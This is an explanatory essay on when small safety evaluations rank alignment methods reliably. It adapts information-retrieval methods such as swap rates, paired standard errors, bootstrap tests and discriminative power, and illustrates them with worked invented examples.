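# When small safety evaluations can be trusted to rank alignment methods correctly

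## What it means to rank alignment methods correctly

An alignment method is a procedure for making an AI model behave as its developers intend. Many of the methods that researchers compare involve fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further, for example on dangerous requests paired with refusals. A paper that proposes a new method usually includes a table in which that method scores better than several older ones, and other researchers choose what to build on partly from such tables. A table can be based on only a few dozen or a few hundred test prompts, one model to grade the answers, and one trained model per method. Whether it ranks the methods in the right order is largely a statistical question, and people who evaluate search engines have worked on a similar question since the 1970s.

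### From a method to a place in the order

An alignment method is a procedure, so researchers score the models it produces. Each training run carries out the method with one random seed, which determines chance details such as the order of the training examples, and produces one trained model. The models from all the methods then answer the same set of items, which are test cases such as prompts or scenarios. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a model may answer the same item differently on a second attempt. Each sampled answer is called a generation. A rater, who may be a person or another language model (called a judge), scores each generation. The researcher then averages each method's scores over the items and ranks the methods by their averages.

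Different items, raters or seeds would have given somewhat different averages, and perhaps a different order. The true order, which nobody observes, is the one the methods would have if the researcher could average over all the items, raters and training runs that the claim is about. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions, so the observed average is only an estimate of the average over that population. The definition here extends the same reasoning to raters and training runs.

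How much there is to average over depends on the claim. "Method A gives fewer harmful answers than method B to English requests for help with crime" covers a smaller population of items than "A is safer than B". A company deciding which of two finished models to release doesn't need to average over training runs, because it is choosing only between those two models. Sometimes the test items are the whole population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with public questions, where the score on exactly those questions is what matters. Papers on alignment methods usually make broader claims, because they recommend a method for other people to train models with, and those models will be given new prompts.

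An invented example will carry the arithmetic. In the long run, method A fails on 10% of prompts and method B on 14%, where a failure is a harmful answer. The failures overlap, because some prompts are hard for both. Out of every 100 prompts the long-run counts are:

| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **A passes** | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| **Total** | 14 | 86 | 100 |

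So A is ahead in the true order, by 4 percentage points. Suppose for the moment that every training run of a method gives an equally safe model and that the judge makes no mistakes. Then only the choice of prompts and the sampling of one answer to each can make the measured order wrong.

### Reliability and validity

A comparison of alignment methods is reliable to the extent that the methods would rank in the same order with new test items, different raters and new training runs. It is valid to the extent that the scores measure what the researcher says they measure, which here is safety. A comparison can be reliable without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly and still omit much of what it should cover.

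Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, provide the best evidence of how much a ranking by benchmark score can differ from a ranking by the property the benchmark is meant to measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers had in mind, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. For capabilities such as reasoning, they mostly did. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero, and some were negative. BBQ, for example, tests for social bias with questions about ambiguous situations. In one, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons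 badly, and the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Using ten times as many BBQ questions would make that ranking more precise, but it would not make it a better ranking of the models by bias.

Well-made benchmarks can still correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues note that a concept like bias may have several dimensions, so two sound tests of it could disagree. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a similar pattern within a single dataset, HarmBench, which contains direct harmful requests, harmful requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Using results from 81 models, they predicted held-out passes and failures clearly better with three underlying traits per model, one for each type of request, than with a single trait.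 About a quarter of the items concern copyright, so a method could move up the HarmBench ranking by improving on copyright alone.

The other half of the ranking problem is reliability. It should be settled first, because there is little point in asking whether the order of A and B reflects their safety if that order would flip on the next hundred prompts. Reliability is the easier half, but it is harder to achieve for safety than for most other subjects. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety benchmarks, observes that consistent scoring is difficult because safety concepts are more subjective and more dependent on context than most of what benchmarks measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and concluded that scores frequently shift with the random seed, the wording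 of the prompt or the version of the evaluator.

### The test collection

Search engines pose a similar problem. No theory predicts how well a search system will do on a new query, so developers have to test it, and queries differ enormously in difficulty. The standard tool is the test collection, which *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) traces back to the early 1950s. A test collection consists of a set of documents, a set of topics, each describing what a user wants to find, and a set of relevance judgments, which record which documents answer which topic. A researcher loads the documents into a search system, submits each topic, and compares the results with the judgments. This gives a score for each topic, such as precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant. The system's score is the average over topics.

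*A few good topics* (Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, 2009) presents retrieval results in a table with a row for each system, a column for each topic and the row averages at the right. A small safety evaluation produces the same kind of table, with methods as rows and prompts as columns. It also has the same purpose as a test collection, which Voorhees describes in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* as a way to compare the relative effectiveness of approaches. Whether one system scores higher than another therefore matters more than the exact score of either.

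The best-known test collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*). The groups run their systems on the same topics and submit the output. Assessors hired by NIST, most of them retired intelligence analysts, then judge a selection of the returned documents, because they cannot read a million documents for each topic. In its *Call for Participation* (2026), NIST set output deadlines between June and August and promised judgments by about the end of September, before a conference in November.

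NIST also archives everything the groups submit, so researchers can take an old year with dozens of systems and 50 topics, discard half the topics, and see whether the order of the systems changes. Most of what the field knows about the reliability of rankings comes from such experiments. Alignment research has few archives like this, which is a good reason to borrow the methods.

| Search evaluation | Evaluation of alignment methods |
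|---|---|
| Topic | Item |
| Document returned by a system | Generation |
| Relevance judgment by an assessor | Score from a rater |
| System | Trained model |
| Run (a system's output for all topics) | A trained model's answers to all items |
| Score on one topic, such as precision | Score on one item, often pass or fail |
| Average over topics | Failure rate |

The word "run" can confuse anyone who reads both the search and alignment literatures. In search, it means a system's output, not a training run.

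### Where the match fails

The table pairs a search system with a trained model and has no row for the method. A search system is usually fixed software that returns the same list each time, but an alignment method produces a different model each time somebody runs it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on harmless data, five times each with the same data and settings but different seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the resulting models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random sampling of the answers may account for some of that nine-point gap, but it is more than twice the gap between A and B in the invented example, even though both figures come from the same training procedure.

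Most comparisons of training recipes assume that running a recipe a second time would return the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training recipes in a different area, states this assumption explicitly and tests it. It found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually cover. The obstacle to repeating training runs is the compute they require. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes an alignment method, reports that retraining every model with several seeds would have exceeded the compute budget. It instead sampled new answers from the same trained models, five times on 50 prompts, and acknowledges that this was no substitute for retraining.

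Safety evaluations also differ from search evaluations in how they are scored. Search assessors now generally judge relevance on a graded scale, and a topic's score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of answers in one of two classes, such as harmful or harmless. Failures can also be very rare. Stewart and colleagues looked at four datasets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests, and found average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of them. When nearly every model passes nearly every item, most items don't affect the ranking. In the example of A and B, both methods have the same outcome on 88 prompts in 100, so only the other 12 affect which method ranks higher.

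Retrieval and alignment evaluations also differ in whether researchers can reuse judgments. Once an assessor has judged a document, that judgment holds for every future system that returns it. A newly generated text matches nothing that anyone has judged before, which Soboroff and Awad name as a barrier now that TREC also evaluates generated answers. Alignment research normally faces this problem because each new method needs new ratings, so the rater's errors affect each comparison anew.

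### Standard errors and paired differences

The standard error of an average is the typical distance between the average on one random set of items and the average over the whole population. For pass-or-fail scores, Miller gives the formula

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the observed failure rate and $n$ the number of items. Suppose 100 prompts happen to give exactly the long-run rates. Method A then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 / 100}$, or 3.0 points, and method B one of 3.5 points. The formula assumes that items are independent draws. Ten rewordings of one prompt are not, and Miller shows that on one reading test with several questions per passage the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

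Treating A and B as if they had faced separate sets of prompts wastes information about the gap between them. It gives the gap a standard error of $\sqrt{3.0^2 + 3.5^2}$, about 4.6 points. Wang compares this to two students who sit exams from different years, where the higher mark may only reflect an easier exam. If both sit the same exam, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out. This matters because prompts vary so much in difficulty. Guiver and colleagues cite an analysis of TREC results in which the topic affected scores more than the system did.

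The remedy is to take the difference between the methods on each prompt before averaging. A prompt scores +1 if only B fails, −1 if only A fails, and 0 if the outcomes agree. In the example, 8 prompts in 100 score +1, 4 score −1 and 88 score 0, so the average difference is still 4 points. The variance of these scores is $0.12 - 0.04^2 = 0.1184$, so their standard deviation is 0.344, or 34.4 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ gives a paired standard error of 3.4 points instead of 4.6. Without pairing, each method would need about 178 prompts for the same precision.

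Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra data, and it is larger when the two methods agree more on which prompts are hard. Wang compared many pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of the paired difference is close to the variance of a single model's score. The invented figures fit this pattern, with a variance of 0.1184 for the paired difference and 0.1204 for B's score.

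With pairing, 100 prompts still don't establish which method is better, even when the measured averages are exactly right. The approximate 95% confidence interval (the observed gap ± 1.96 standard errors) runs from −2.7 to +10.7 points, which includes zero. This interval accounts only for the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. If B's failure rate also varies by several points between training runs, the real uncertainty is wider, and no one can detect this from a single run's scores.

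### Agreement between two orders

With more than two methods, a researcher needs a measure of how far an observed order departs from the true one, or from the order on another set of items. The usual choice is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of methods and asks whether the two orders agree on which of them is better. With $C$ pairs in agreement and $D$ reversed, and no ties, MathWorld's *Kendall Tau* gives

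$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is now the number of methods and the denominator is the number of pairs. Add a method C to the example, with a failure rate of 30%, so that the true order is A, B, C. An evaluation that returns B, A, C has reversed one pair of three, and tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If it returns B, C, A, two pairs are wrong and tau is −0.33. A fully reversed order gives −1. (The share of reversed pairs, which becomes the swap rate when the two orders come from two comparable sets of items, is $(1-\tau)/2$.)

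Search researchers have often treated two rankings as practically the same when tau is 0.9 or higher. This threshold suits tables with dozens of systems. With three methods, tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so only identical rankings meet it. With ten methods, at most two of the 45 pairs can be reversed.

Tau also ignores how far apart two methods are. Reversing A and B, which are 4 points apart, lowers tau as much as reversing B and C, which are 16 apart, although the second mistake would lead a developer to a much worse method. Guiver and colleagues therefore also use an error rate that weights each reversed pair by its true difference and divides by the sum of all the differences. The gaps in the example are 4, 16 and 20 points, which add up to 40, so reversing A and B gives an error rate of 4/40, or 0.10, and reversing B and C gives 16/40, or 0.40.

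## Measuring how often a second set of items reverses a ranking

Kendall's tau and the weighted error rate can compare an observed order with the true one, but the true order is unknown. A researcher can instead get a second observed order from a comparable set of prompts. If the two sets put two methods in opposite orders, one of the orders must be wrong. The swap rate is the share of method pairs that reverse in this way. Search researchers have measured it since the late 1990s, mostly by splitting old TREC topic sets in two. Their procedure works on any table that has a score for each method on each item.

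### The procedure

The researcher needs the score of every method on every item, because the averages alone cannot be split. The steps are:

1. Split the items at random into two sets of equal size, with no item in both.
2. On the first set, record for each pair of methods which one has the better average, and by how much.
3. On the second set, record which one has the better average.
4. Sort the pairs into bins by the size of the gap on the first set, for example under 1 point, 1 to 2 points, and so on.
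5. In each bin, divide the number of pairs that reversed on the second set by the number of pairs in the bin.
6. Repeat with new random splits and add up the counts.

This gives a curve of reversals against gap size. A researcher who sees a gap of, say, 3 points can use the curve to estimate how often a second set with the same number of items would reverse it. Without the bins, the same counts give one overall swap rate.

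Binning pairs of methods by their first observed gap is informative because the researcher doesn't know the true gaps, and pairs with large observed gaps tend to have large true ones. If method A beats method B by 4 points in the long run, the probability that a fresh set of prompts puts A ahead is the same whether the previous set showed a gap of 1 point or 10. But if the true gaps between methods in some field follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measured gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, as for A and B on 100 prompts, a second set would reverse an observed gap of 4 points 27% of the time, a gap of 8 points 11% of the time, and a gap of about 11 points 5% of the time.

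If the methods are more alike, and their true gaps have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same observed gap of 4 points reverses 40% of the time. A curve from one population of systems may therefore be wrong for another, even if both are tested on the same number of items.

Pass-or-fail scores can produce ties, a complication that search researchers rarely face. In a set of 100 prompts that matches the long-run rates exactly, only B fails on 8 prompts and only A fails on 4. Randomly splitting this set into two sets of 50 reverses the order of A and B about 15% of the time. Another 24% of the time, the methods tie on one of the two sets. The swap rate is 27% if a tie counts as half a reversal and 39% if it counts as a full one. Either rule is defensible, but a swap rate means little unless the researcher says which one was used.

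### The experiments on search systems

For a long time, search researchers had only rules of thumb for how many topics a comparison needed. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen wrote in 1976, as quoted by Guiver and colleagues, that fewer than 75 requests were of little use, 250 were usually acceptable and 1,000 were sometimes necessary. Early TREC collections, with 50 topics a year, were too small by this standard.

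Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, took 61 runs from the fifth TREC and divided the 50 topics into two sets of 25, one representing the test collection and the other real use. He then looked for pairs in which one system was significantly better on the first set (by a margin that chance in the choice of topics would seldom produce) but no better on the second. Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, report that he found 7 inconsistent pairs in approximately 4,500. The total is puzzling, since 61 runs form only 1,830 pairs, but inconsistencies were evidently rare. Zobel concluded that the results were reliable.

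His figure is not a swap rate, because he counted a pair against the collection only if the first difference was significant. This left out all the reversals among close pairs, which someone who ranks methods by their averages without a significance test would also encounter.

Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, counted every reversal and sorted the pairs of systems by the size of the gap between their scores. They made fifty random splits instead of one, used several TREC collections, and left out the worst quarter of the systems. Their score was mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when a system places relevant documents near the top of its list. For one topic, each relevant document the system returns gets a value equal to the share of documents up to and including it that are relevant, and each relevant document it misses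 gets zero. Average precision is the mean of these values. If a topic has two relevant documents and the system returns them in first and fourth place, the values are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. MAP is the mean of average precision over all topics, and a point is 0.01.

With 25 topics, two systems had to differ by 0.08 or 0.09 in MAP before fewer than 5% of pairs reversed. Voorhees and Buckley projected that a difference of 0.05 or 0.06 would be enough with 50 topics. Even that is a large gap, since a system with a MAP of 0.25 would have to improve by more than a fifth to reach it. The error rates were higher than Voorhees and Buckley had expected, and they warned against concluding from a few topics that one method is better than another.

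Leaving out the worst systems made the test harder and more realistic. A very bad system loses to everything on every set of topics, so each one adds many pairs that never reverse. In the invented example, results from two fresh sets of 100 prompts differ on the order of A and B roughly 22% of the time. Method C, with a failure rate of 30%, almost never beats either of them. Adding C to the comparison lowers the average swap rate over the three pairs to about 7%, although the order of A and B is no more certain than before. A paper can lower its swap rate in the same way by including the original model, without any safety training, among its alignment methods.

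Voorhees and Buckley also looked separately at systems from the same research group, which are often variants of one another. Ferro and Sanderson report that pairs of these systems had lower error rates than pairs from the whole field, even though their small true gaps should make reversals more common. A likely reason is that variants do poorly on the same topics, so comparing them topic by topic removes more of the noise. Alignment methods that start from the same base model may resemble these variants more than they resemble systems from different groups.

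Ferro and Sanderson concluded that earlier research on the reliability of test collections may be flawed because of the types of system it compared. They drew pairs of topic sets of various sizes, 1,000 times for each size. For every pair of systems, they recorded whether the two sets agreed on the order and whether the difference was significant on both, one or neither. Their "disagreement rate" is the same as the swap rate. It counts every reversal, significant or not, so it doesn't depend on the choice of significance test. They can also use these records to calculate how often the order reverses for any one pair of systems. A developer choosing between two versions of a system needs that figure more than the average over all pairs.

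The method also works outside document search. In *Evaluating the Evaluation*, Voorhees applied this kind of analysis to the question-answering task at TREC 2002. She found the comparative results stable and estimated how far apart two scores had to be before one could confidently call the systems different. That gap has to be estimated from data on the task in question, because it depends on the score and on how much the items vary.

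### A correct order and a repeatable order

The swap rate measures how often two sets of items rank two methods in opposite orders, but a researcher usually wants to know how often one set ranks them correctly. These measures are easy to confuse because both are percentages about the same pair of methods.

In the running example, the true gap is 4 points and the paired standard error at 100 prompts is 3.44 points. The true gap is therefore 4/3.44, or 1.16, standard errors above zero. If the measured gap follows a normal distribution, it lands on the correct side of zero with probability 0.8775, so 100 prompts put A ahead of B about 88% of the time. (An exact count gives nearly the same answer if a coin toss settles the ties, which come up in about 6% of sets.)

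Now draw two fresh sets of 100 prompts. They disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round. With $p$ for the probability that one set is right, the swap rate $s$ is

$$s = 2p(1-p)$$

which here is 2 × 0.8775 × 0.1225 = 0.215, or about 22%. A single set is wrong only 12% of the time, but a comparison of two sets has two chances to go wrong. On the other hand, two sets that are both wrong agree with each other. This happens about 1.5% of the time, and the swap rate counts it as a success.

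| Prompts in each set | One set gives the correct order | Two sets disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 40% |
| 50 | 79% | 33% |
| 100 | 88% | 22% |
| 200 | 95% | 10% |
| 400 | 99% | 2% |

For a single pair, the formula can be turned round:

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{1-2s}}{2}$$

For a swap rate of 21.5%, the formula gives a 0.8775 probability of ranking the pair correctly. Applying the formula to the average swap rate of many pairs always overstates accuracy when the pairs differ in how close they are. Suppose half the pairs in a table are so close that they reverse 50% of the time and the other half never reverse. The average swap rate is 25%, for which the formula gives 85% correct. The true figure is 75%, because half the pairs are ranked correctly every time and the rest only half the time.

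The formula also assumes that each set ranks the methods correctly more often than not, which may be false if the scores are biased. If a judge mistakes B's long disclaimers for refusals, B may come out ahead on nearly every set of prompts. The swap rate will then be close to zero even though the ranking is wrong, because it measures only the ranking's reliability across sets.

### Two halves of one small set

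The table above assumes that the researcher can draw fresh prompts at will. In practice the researcher has only one set, which can be split into two halves. Mark Sanderson and Justin Zobel examined this problem in 2005, when they repeated Voorhees and Buckley's study on 18,460 pairs of runs. They pointed out that two halves with no topic in common are not independent, because the topics in the first half determine which ones are left for the second.

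Suppose A leads B by 4 points on a set of 200 prompts, which is then split into two equal halves. The gaps on the two halves must average 4 points, so if A leads by 10 points on the first half, B must lead by 2 on the second. A large gap on the first half therefore makes a reversal more likely on the second half than it would be on a fresh set of prompts. This inflates the error rate, especially in the bins for large gaps, where researchers most want to trust it.

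The alternative is to draw with replacement, putting each topic back before drawing the next. The contents of the second set then don't depend on the first. But the same topic can appear in both sets, which makes them agree more than two fresh sets would, so this method underestimates the error rate. Sanderson and Zobel treated the error rates from the two methods as upper and lower bounds. With 50 topics, the better system's relative lead had to be 25 to 30% to keep reversals rare in the splits without replacement, and 15 to 20% in the draws with replacement. For a system with a MAP of 0.25, the 5 or 6 points that Voorhees and Buckley had projected fall between these two ranges.

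The upper bound may deserve more weight. The mirror effect arises within one fixed collection. If the items are a random draw from a much larger population, the prompts in one half don't affect the prompts in the other. The distortions then cancel over many collections, and separate halves give the right swap rate on average for sets of that size. Draws with replacement don't, because the overlap biases the estimate in the same direction for every collection. In any single collection, though, the split estimate can be well off. The 100 prompts above, which matched the long-run rates exactly, gave a swap rate of 27% between halves of 50, while fresh sets of 50 would disagree 33% of the time. Making 1,000 splits instead of 50 reduces the error from the random choice of splits, but not the error from which 100 prompts went into the set.

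Neither of the two relative figures carries over to failure rates, because with pass-or-fail scores, whether a difference meets a relative threshold can depend on whether the researcher counts passes or failures. Method A has 29% fewer failures than method B (10% against 14%), which would seem to meet the threshold, but only 5% more passes (90% against 86%), which would not, even though the data and the uncertainty are the same.

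Splitting also halves the size of the sets being compared. With 100 prompts, it estimates how often sets of 50 disagree, but the researcher wants to know about sets of 100. Voorhees and Buckley had the same problem. Their collections had 50 topics, so they could compute error rates directly only for sets of up to 25. They estimated the rate for 50 by fitting a curve to the rates for smaller sets and extending it.

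For one pair of methods and independent prompts, projecting the swap rate to a larger set is simple. A swap rate of 33% at 50 prompts implies a 79% chance of the correct order, which puts the true gap 0.82 standard errors above zero. Doubling the number of prompts multiplies this distance by $\sqrt{2}$, to 1.16, which gives the table's 88% chance of the correct order and 22% swap rate. This projection assumes that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. It shrinks more slowly if many of the added prompts are rewordings of old ones. It also may not shrink as expected if the added prompts come from a different source and the methods differ more erratically on them. When the projection covers many pairs at once, the researcher also has to guess the shape of the curve, and cannot tell from 25 topics whether it bends later on.

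High agreement between the order on 80 prompts and the order on the full set of 100 is no sign that another 100 would agree. The 80 are part of the 100, so the two orders have to converge as the subset grows, and at 100 prompts they are identical by definition. Comparing a subset with the full set therefore doesn't get round the limit, although it allows subsets of 60, 80 or even 99 prompts.

The better remedy is a larger collection. Testing two separate sets of 50 topics directly takes at least 100. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2005) describes a track with 250, which Voorhees used to study how stable different scores were. Voorhees (2009), in *Topic set size redux*, revisited the earlier projections using sets that actually contained 50 topics. She found that even statistically significant differences could be wrong, including some in which one system led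 by more than 10% in relative terms. This is consistent with Sanderson and Zobel's bounds, both of which are above 10%, but it shows that a significant result on 50 topics is not always sufficient. Voorhees advised researchers to remain sceptical of conclusions that rest on a single test collection.

### The bootstrap version

A more recent variant avoids halving the set by using the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by drawing repeatedly, with replacement, from the existing one. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, used it on 11 search systems and four datasets of 50 to 648 queries. From each dataset they drew as many queries as it contained, so some queries appeared several times and others not at all. They then recomputed every system's average and ranked the systems again, repeating the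 process 10,000 times. The swap probability of a pair of systems is the share of these draws in which their order reverses. They classed a pair as uncertain if this was above 5%.

For A and B, again with 100 prompts that match the long-run rates, B ranks ahead in about 9% of bootstrap draws and ties with A in 6%. With each tie counted as half a swap, the swap probability is 12%. Nelson and colleagues would class the pair as uncertain.

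This 12% corresponds to the 12% chance that one set of 100 prompts gives the wrong order, because the bootstrap compares each draw with the order on the full set, which stands in for the true order. It is not comparable to a swap rate of 22%, which comes from comparing two samples with each other. Switching from split halves to the bootstrap would lower the figure from 27% to 12% on the same data, partly because the sets are twice as large and partly because only one of the two rankings being compared varies.

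Because the bootstrap uses the observed order in place of the true one, it can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Suppose the 100 prompts had happened to favor A more, with only B failing on 10 and only A failing on 2. The observed gap would then be 8 points, double the true one, and the bootstrap swap probability would be only about 1%. About 15% of all sets of 100 prompts would show a gap at least that large. The bootstrap cannot detect that a sample was lucky, so a swap probability of 1% does not mean that the order has a 99% chance of being correct.

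In this example, the 5% threshold still works quite well as a rule for when to declare an order, because it rarely declares the wrong one. Over many sets of 100 prompts, it would declare A safer in a little more than a third of them, wrongly declare B safer in fewer than one in a hundred, and leave the pair undecided in the rest, which is well over half.

Nelson and colleagues used the swap probability to help test whether a language model could replace human assessors. They compared the order of the systems under the model's judgments with the order under human judgments, and counted 27 pairs whose order differed on the main score. For 20 of these, the order was uncertain even under the human judgments, so they attributed those disagreements to noise and concluded that 97% of pairwise orderings were preserved.

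This reading is generous to the model. Both rankings used the same queries, so the difference between them has to come from the judgments. The bootstrap shows that the systems in those 20 pairs were too close for the queries to separate them. That makes the disagreements less serious, but they are still disagreements. The rule also counts more of the model's departures from the human order as noise when there are fewer queries, because more pairs become uncertain.

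### Applying it to alignment methods

The curve of reversals against gap size needs many pairs. TREC tracks typically have between 50 and 150 runs, or 1,200 to 11,000 pairs. An alignment paper that compares five methods has only ten pairs, so most of the bins would be empty. Repeated splits don't help, because they reuse the same ten pairs. It makes more sense to report a figure for each pair, either the share of random splits that reverse it or its bootstrap swap probability. Researchers could plot a curve if they pooled item-level scores from many papers that used the same prompts and scoring.

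When splitting the prompts into halves, the researcher should keep all rewordings of a request in the same half. Otherwise each half contains near-copies of the other's prompts, and the halves agree for a reason that would not hold with new requests. For the same reason, a bootstrap should draw whole groups of rewordings instead of single prompts. If a fresh set would have the same mix of categories, the researcher can split each category between the halves, so that neither half of HarmBench, for example, contains mostly copyright requests by accident. But if the claim is meant to hold for other kinds of harmful request too, splitting within the existing categories will make the order look more repeatable than it is.

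Both halves also come from the same trained models and the same judge. In the example, B fails on 14% of prompts when averaged over training runs. Suppose the researcher's one B model fails on only 5%. That model is safer than a typical model from method A, and with enough prompts it will have the lower failure rate on both halves of nearly every split. The swap rate will be close to zero even though the paper wrongly ranks B above A, and adding prompts will make that wrong ranking more repeatable.

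## Choosing a score and a significance test that can tell methods apart

Researchers who run the same methods on the same prompts can still disagree about which differences in score are real. One may count harmful answers while another grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and they may use different significance tests. A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that two methods are equally good in the long run. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below a chosen significance level, usually 0.05.

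### Discriminative power

The discriminative power of a score is the share of method pairs that it separates at a chosen significance level on a given set of items. Tetsuya Sakai introduced it in 2006 to compare the scores that search researchers use. As Sakai explains in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, it can be worked out with a bootstrap test on every pair of systems:

1. Subtract one system's score from the other's on each topic. Divide the average difference by its standard error, and call the result $t$.
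2. Subtract the average difference from each topic's difference. The adjusted differences now average zero, as the null hypothesis requires.
3. Draw as many adjusted differences as there are topics, with replacement, and compute $t$ for this draw. Repeat the draw many times, for example 1,000.
4. Take as the p-value the share of draws in which $t$ is at least as far from zero as it was in the real data.
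5. After testing every pair, sort the pairs by p-value and plot them as a curve. A more discriminating score has a lower curve.
6. Divide the number of pairs below the significance level by the number of all pairs.

The results also give an estimate of how large a gap between two systems must be to be significant. The procedure uses all the topics at once, so this estimate applies to the full set, whereas estimates from swap rates apply to halves of it.

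*On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Sakai, 2007) applied the procedure to results from NTCIR, a Japanese evaluation series similar to TREC. One collection had 50 topics and the best run from each of 15 teams, giving 105 pairs of runs. At the 0.05 level, average precision separated 77 pairs, or 73%, and the estimated gap needed for significance was 0.09. The other scores separated between 68% and 76%. The scores differed more at the stricter 0.01 level, where average precision separated 61% of pairs and Q-measure, a version of average precision that accounts for degrees of relevance, separated 65%. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives relevant documents less credit the further down the list they appear, separated between 47% and 59%, depending on how steeply the credit fell.

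*The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) found a slightly different order on five TREC collections. On average, nDCG separated 70% of pairs of systems, average precision 68%, and precision over the first ten documents only 59%. The study kept the weakest systems, which inflates discriminative power just as it lowers the swap rate, so only the order of the scores is informative.

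*Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (Sakai, 2007) compared seven scores on four NTCIR data sets and found the results generally consistent with those of the swap method. One exception is precision over the first 1,000 documents. Webber and colleagues recount that an early study by Buckley and Voorhees ranked it among the scores with the fewest reversals, while Sakai's first study found it the least discriminative.

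Different data may explain this, but the two measures can also rank scores differently on the same data. Suppose one score puts every pair of methods 1.5 standard errors apart in the long run. Two sets of items then order 12% of pairs differently, and a significance test separates about a third of pairs. Suppose another score puts half the pairs very far apart and leaves the other half exactly tied in the long run. The two sets then order 25% of pairs differently, but the test separates slightly more than half.

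### Scores that use more of the data

Webber and colleagues found that nDCG separated so many pairs mainly because it counts documents further down the list. On the TREC-8 collection, recall (the share of all relevant documents that a system returns) separated 60% of pairs when they counted only the first 10 documents and 68% when they counted 100. At a depth of 100, the best and worst of the scores they compared were only 4 percentage points apart, so the choice of formula mattered less than the depth.

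A score based on ten documents is coarse, because one document moving from tenth to eleventh place can change a topic's precision by 0.1. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, found that differences between systems had two to four times the standard deviation in such shallow scores as in deeper ones. With the same number of topics, the average difference is therefore noisier for shallow scores.

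Pass-or-fail scoring of harm is coarser still. In the running example, it treats methods A and B as tied on 88 of 100 prompts. Some of those ties may hide real differences, for example if both answers pass but one contains a few usable hints. Suppose a rater grades harm from 0 to 4, and the grades differ by 2 on each of the 12 prompts where only one method fails. Among the 88 ties, B's answer is one grade worse on 20 prompts, A's is one grade worse on 8, and the grades are equal on the rest. The average gap is then 0.20 grades with a standard error of 0.085, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the same test on the pass-or-fail scores.

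Grading helps here only because the small differences favor the same method as the large ones. If the small differences split evenly, with 14 prompts each way, the p-value is 0.36, which is higher than without grades. The extra grades would then add variation but no information about which method is safer. Sakai's results for search suggest that the gain from grading may be small. At the 0.05 level, the best graded score separated only four more of the 105 pairs than average precision, which treats every document as either relevant or not, and some graded scores separated fewer.

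A graded score compares methods by the average severity of their answers, so many slightly worse answers can outweigh one that gives complete instructions for a weapon. If the claim is about how often a method produces a seriously harmful answer, the pass-or-fail score is the right one, even if it needs more prompts. The grades can still appear as a secondary result.

### A score that separates methods for the wrong reason

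High discriminative power is not evidence that a score measures safety. Webber and colleagues point out that ranking search systems by name would be perfectly consistent and highly discriminative. Response length is a more realistic example for alignment methods. If method A usually refuses in one sentence and method B in three paragraphs, A's answers will be shorter on nearly every prompt. A test on word counts would then separate the methods with a p-value close to zero, even though word counts don't measure harm. If a judge tends to mark long answers as harmful, its safety scores will also partly measure length.

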